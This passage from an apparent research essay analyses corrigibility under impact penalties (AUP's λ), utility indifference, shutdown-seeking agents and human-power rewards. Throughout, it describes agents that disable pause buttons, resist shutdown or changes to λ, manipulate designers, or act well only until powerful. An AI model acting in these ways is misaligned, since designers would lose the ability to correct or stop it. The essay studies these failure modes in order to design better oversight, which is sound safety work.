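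Soares and colleagues describe an agent that behaves as its designers want until it is powerful enough to prevent correction, and then pursues its own goal. A schedule that relaxes the penalty after each round of good behavior would give such an agent more and more freedom.

It is unclear whether real agents plan this way, and nobody appears to have tested it with an impact penalty. Standard training rewards each episode separately, so an agent has no direct reason to plan across updates. The concern applies mainly to agents that keep memories between episodes, or that have learned goals of their own and understand how their training works.

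### A change that AUP does not penalize

AUP protects shutdown better than it protects other corrections, such as a change to λ, because shutdown affects what the agent could achieve for every auxiliary goal, while a new λ affects only what the agent will choose to do. Each auxiliary Q-value measures what the agent could achieve if it pursued that goal as well as it can, so the value is the same at λ = 0.1 and λ = 5. The agent could therefore prevent a change in λ, for instance by persuading the designers that none is needed, without changing any Q-value or incurring a penalty.

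The designers could require a shutdown before every change in λ, so that resisting the change means resisting the shutdown. This helps only partly, because the penalty for avoiding a temporary shutdown is small. If the agent expects to be off for ten steps and then run again, its Q-value for staying on falls only from 250 to about 240, and avoiding the pause has a scaled penalty of about 0.04. The pause would also reduce the agent's future task reward by about 4%, so the penalty is proportionate to the delay. But the agent may lose far more from the new λ, and the penalty doesn't increase to match.

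Soares and colleagues consider a separate penalty for manipulating the designers generally unsatisfactory as a remedy, because the agent still wants its designers to believe something false and now has a reason to look for ways to mislead them that the definition of manipulation misses. They compare it to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to counteract the heating coil. They think it is already a mistake to build an agent that searches for ways around its designers, even if the search is likely to fail.

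### Paying the agent not to care

Another approach is to compensate the agent for being corrected. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, describes an AI that people plan to destroy with explosives if it turns against them. The threat gives the AI a reason to take control of the explosives or of the person holding the detonator. Compensation is supposed to remove that reason by making the AI indifferent to whether the explosives go off.

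The compensation has to match the agent's loss exactly. In the three-plan example, raising λ from 0.1 to 1 lowers the agent's score by 0.12 per round, measured with its present λ. If the designers compensate it by less than that, it still has a reason to prevent the increase. If they compensate it by more, it has a reason to bring the increase about, and the easiest way might be to cause some harm. Soares and colleagues prove both results for a shutdown button.

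They then study a formula that recalculates the compensation after each action, so that the agent always expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the button. The agent no longer gives up anything to change the probability of a press, but two problems remain.

One problem is that the agent gains by making bad luck trigger the button. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. It expects 5 if it only watches, but it could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the agent expects 10 if the button isn't pressed, and the formula also gives it 10 when the arm presses the button. An agent compensated in this way for changes in λ might arrange for λ to rise whenever its work went badly.

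The agent also won't give up anything, however small, to keep the button working. If it writes software for a fleet of construction machines, it won't spend even a minute making them respond to a shutdown command. This makes the subagent problem worse, because neither the penalty nor the button would constrain the machines.

Soares and colleagues want an agent that shuts down on command, has no reason to prevent or cause the command, builds only agents that obey it, and otherwise does its task. They found no formula that meets all these conditions. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) drops the requirement that the agent be indifferent to the command and proposes agents whose goal is to be shut down. If such an agent found a way to escape control, it would switch itself off, which would also warn people that it had become dangerously capable. Soares and colleagues object that it might manipulate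 people into shutting it down, but the paper argues that this problem is not so serious.

### Rewarding human power

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose an agent that earns reward for increasing people's power, with no task reward and no penalty on its own power. They measure a person's power roughly as the number of goals the person can achieve, giving extra weight to goals the person can achieve reliably. In a gridworld, a robot trained this way fetched a key, unlocked a door and moved aside for a person in all five training runs, without knowing where the person wanted to go.

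Being able to pause a robot is a form of power, so such an agent has a reason to accept correction. In Heitzig and Potham's analysis, the robot usually keeps its pause button working but disables it if it considers itself very empowering. It weighs the value of the button against the help that people would lose during a pause. Their experiment did not test this result.

Heitzig and Potham give a numerical example in which a person can achieve 100 goals with the robot's help and x goals without it, and pauses the robot on 1% of steps. The robot's reward at each step is −1 divided by the number of goals within reach. They report that the robot disables its buttons only if x is about 1 or less.

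That threshold looks too low. A working pause button adds one goal to the person's 100, which improves the reward from −1/100 to −1/101, about 0.0001 per step. A pause lowers the reward to −1/(x + 1) while it lasts. Even if the person always restarts the robot one step later, the two effects balance when x is about 49. By this calculation, the robot disables its pause button whenever it more than doubles what the person can do. The robot also becomes harder to pause as it becomes more useful. If its help raised the total to 1,000 goals, it would disable the button unless the person could achieve about 900 of them alone.

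Heitzig and Potham note that the robot refuses a pause only when refusing increases human power, so they aren't sure the refusal is undesirable. But the robot judges this with its own model of the world, and people need a pause button most when that model is wrong.

### Who should change λ, and on what evidence

The agent should not control λ or be the only source of the evidence that the designers use to set it. Orseau and Armstrong's agents respond only to signals that their designers specified, such as a digitally signed message, and it makes sense to restrict changes to λ in the same way. Otherwise the agent, or anyone who wants more work from it, can try to weaken its penalty.

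Anyone on duty should be able to stop the agent, because an unnecessary stop usually only delays the work. Lowering the penalty strength λ should require the agreement of someone who doesn't gain from the extra output, because competition pushes developers to lower it too fast. Raising λ is not a substitute for stopping the agent, because it takes time to change a trained agent's behavior and can make matters worse if the baseline is unsafe or the impact measure misses a harmful plan.

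An idle agent is weak evidence that λ is too high, because a beginner, an agent with no usable range and an agent that is holding back all look the same. Designers can learn more by training a copy in a simulator without the penalty and checking whether it can do the task. Before they lower λ on the real agent, they can run a copy at the new value with a working off-switch in reach to see whether it disables the switch. In the arithmetic above, an agent with the longer comparison starts to disable the switch at λ = 0.5, while the three-plan agent stays careful down to 0.25. Designers who test only for side effects could therefore approve a value at which the agent resists shutdown.

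The designers need evidence of harm from records that the agent can't edit and from reporters whom it can't reward or punish. If the penalty strength, λ, adjusts automatically based on these records, the designers can let it rise without approval but require a person to approve any fall below a set level.

Designers can also make changes in λ harder to exploit by keeping it constant within each episode and leaving it out of what the agent observes. Turner and colleagues' gridworld agents could not observe the time step, so they could not have timed their actions to a schedule. However, agents sometimes need such information. For example, Simmer's agents had to see their remaining safety budget to choose well. Orseau and Armstrong want an agent that knows about a planned interruption to prepare for it by leaving its work in a safe state, and they suspect that this will need a completely different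 solution. A language model that can read its developers' documents may learn the schedule anyway, so designers should choose one that would still be safe if the agent knew it.
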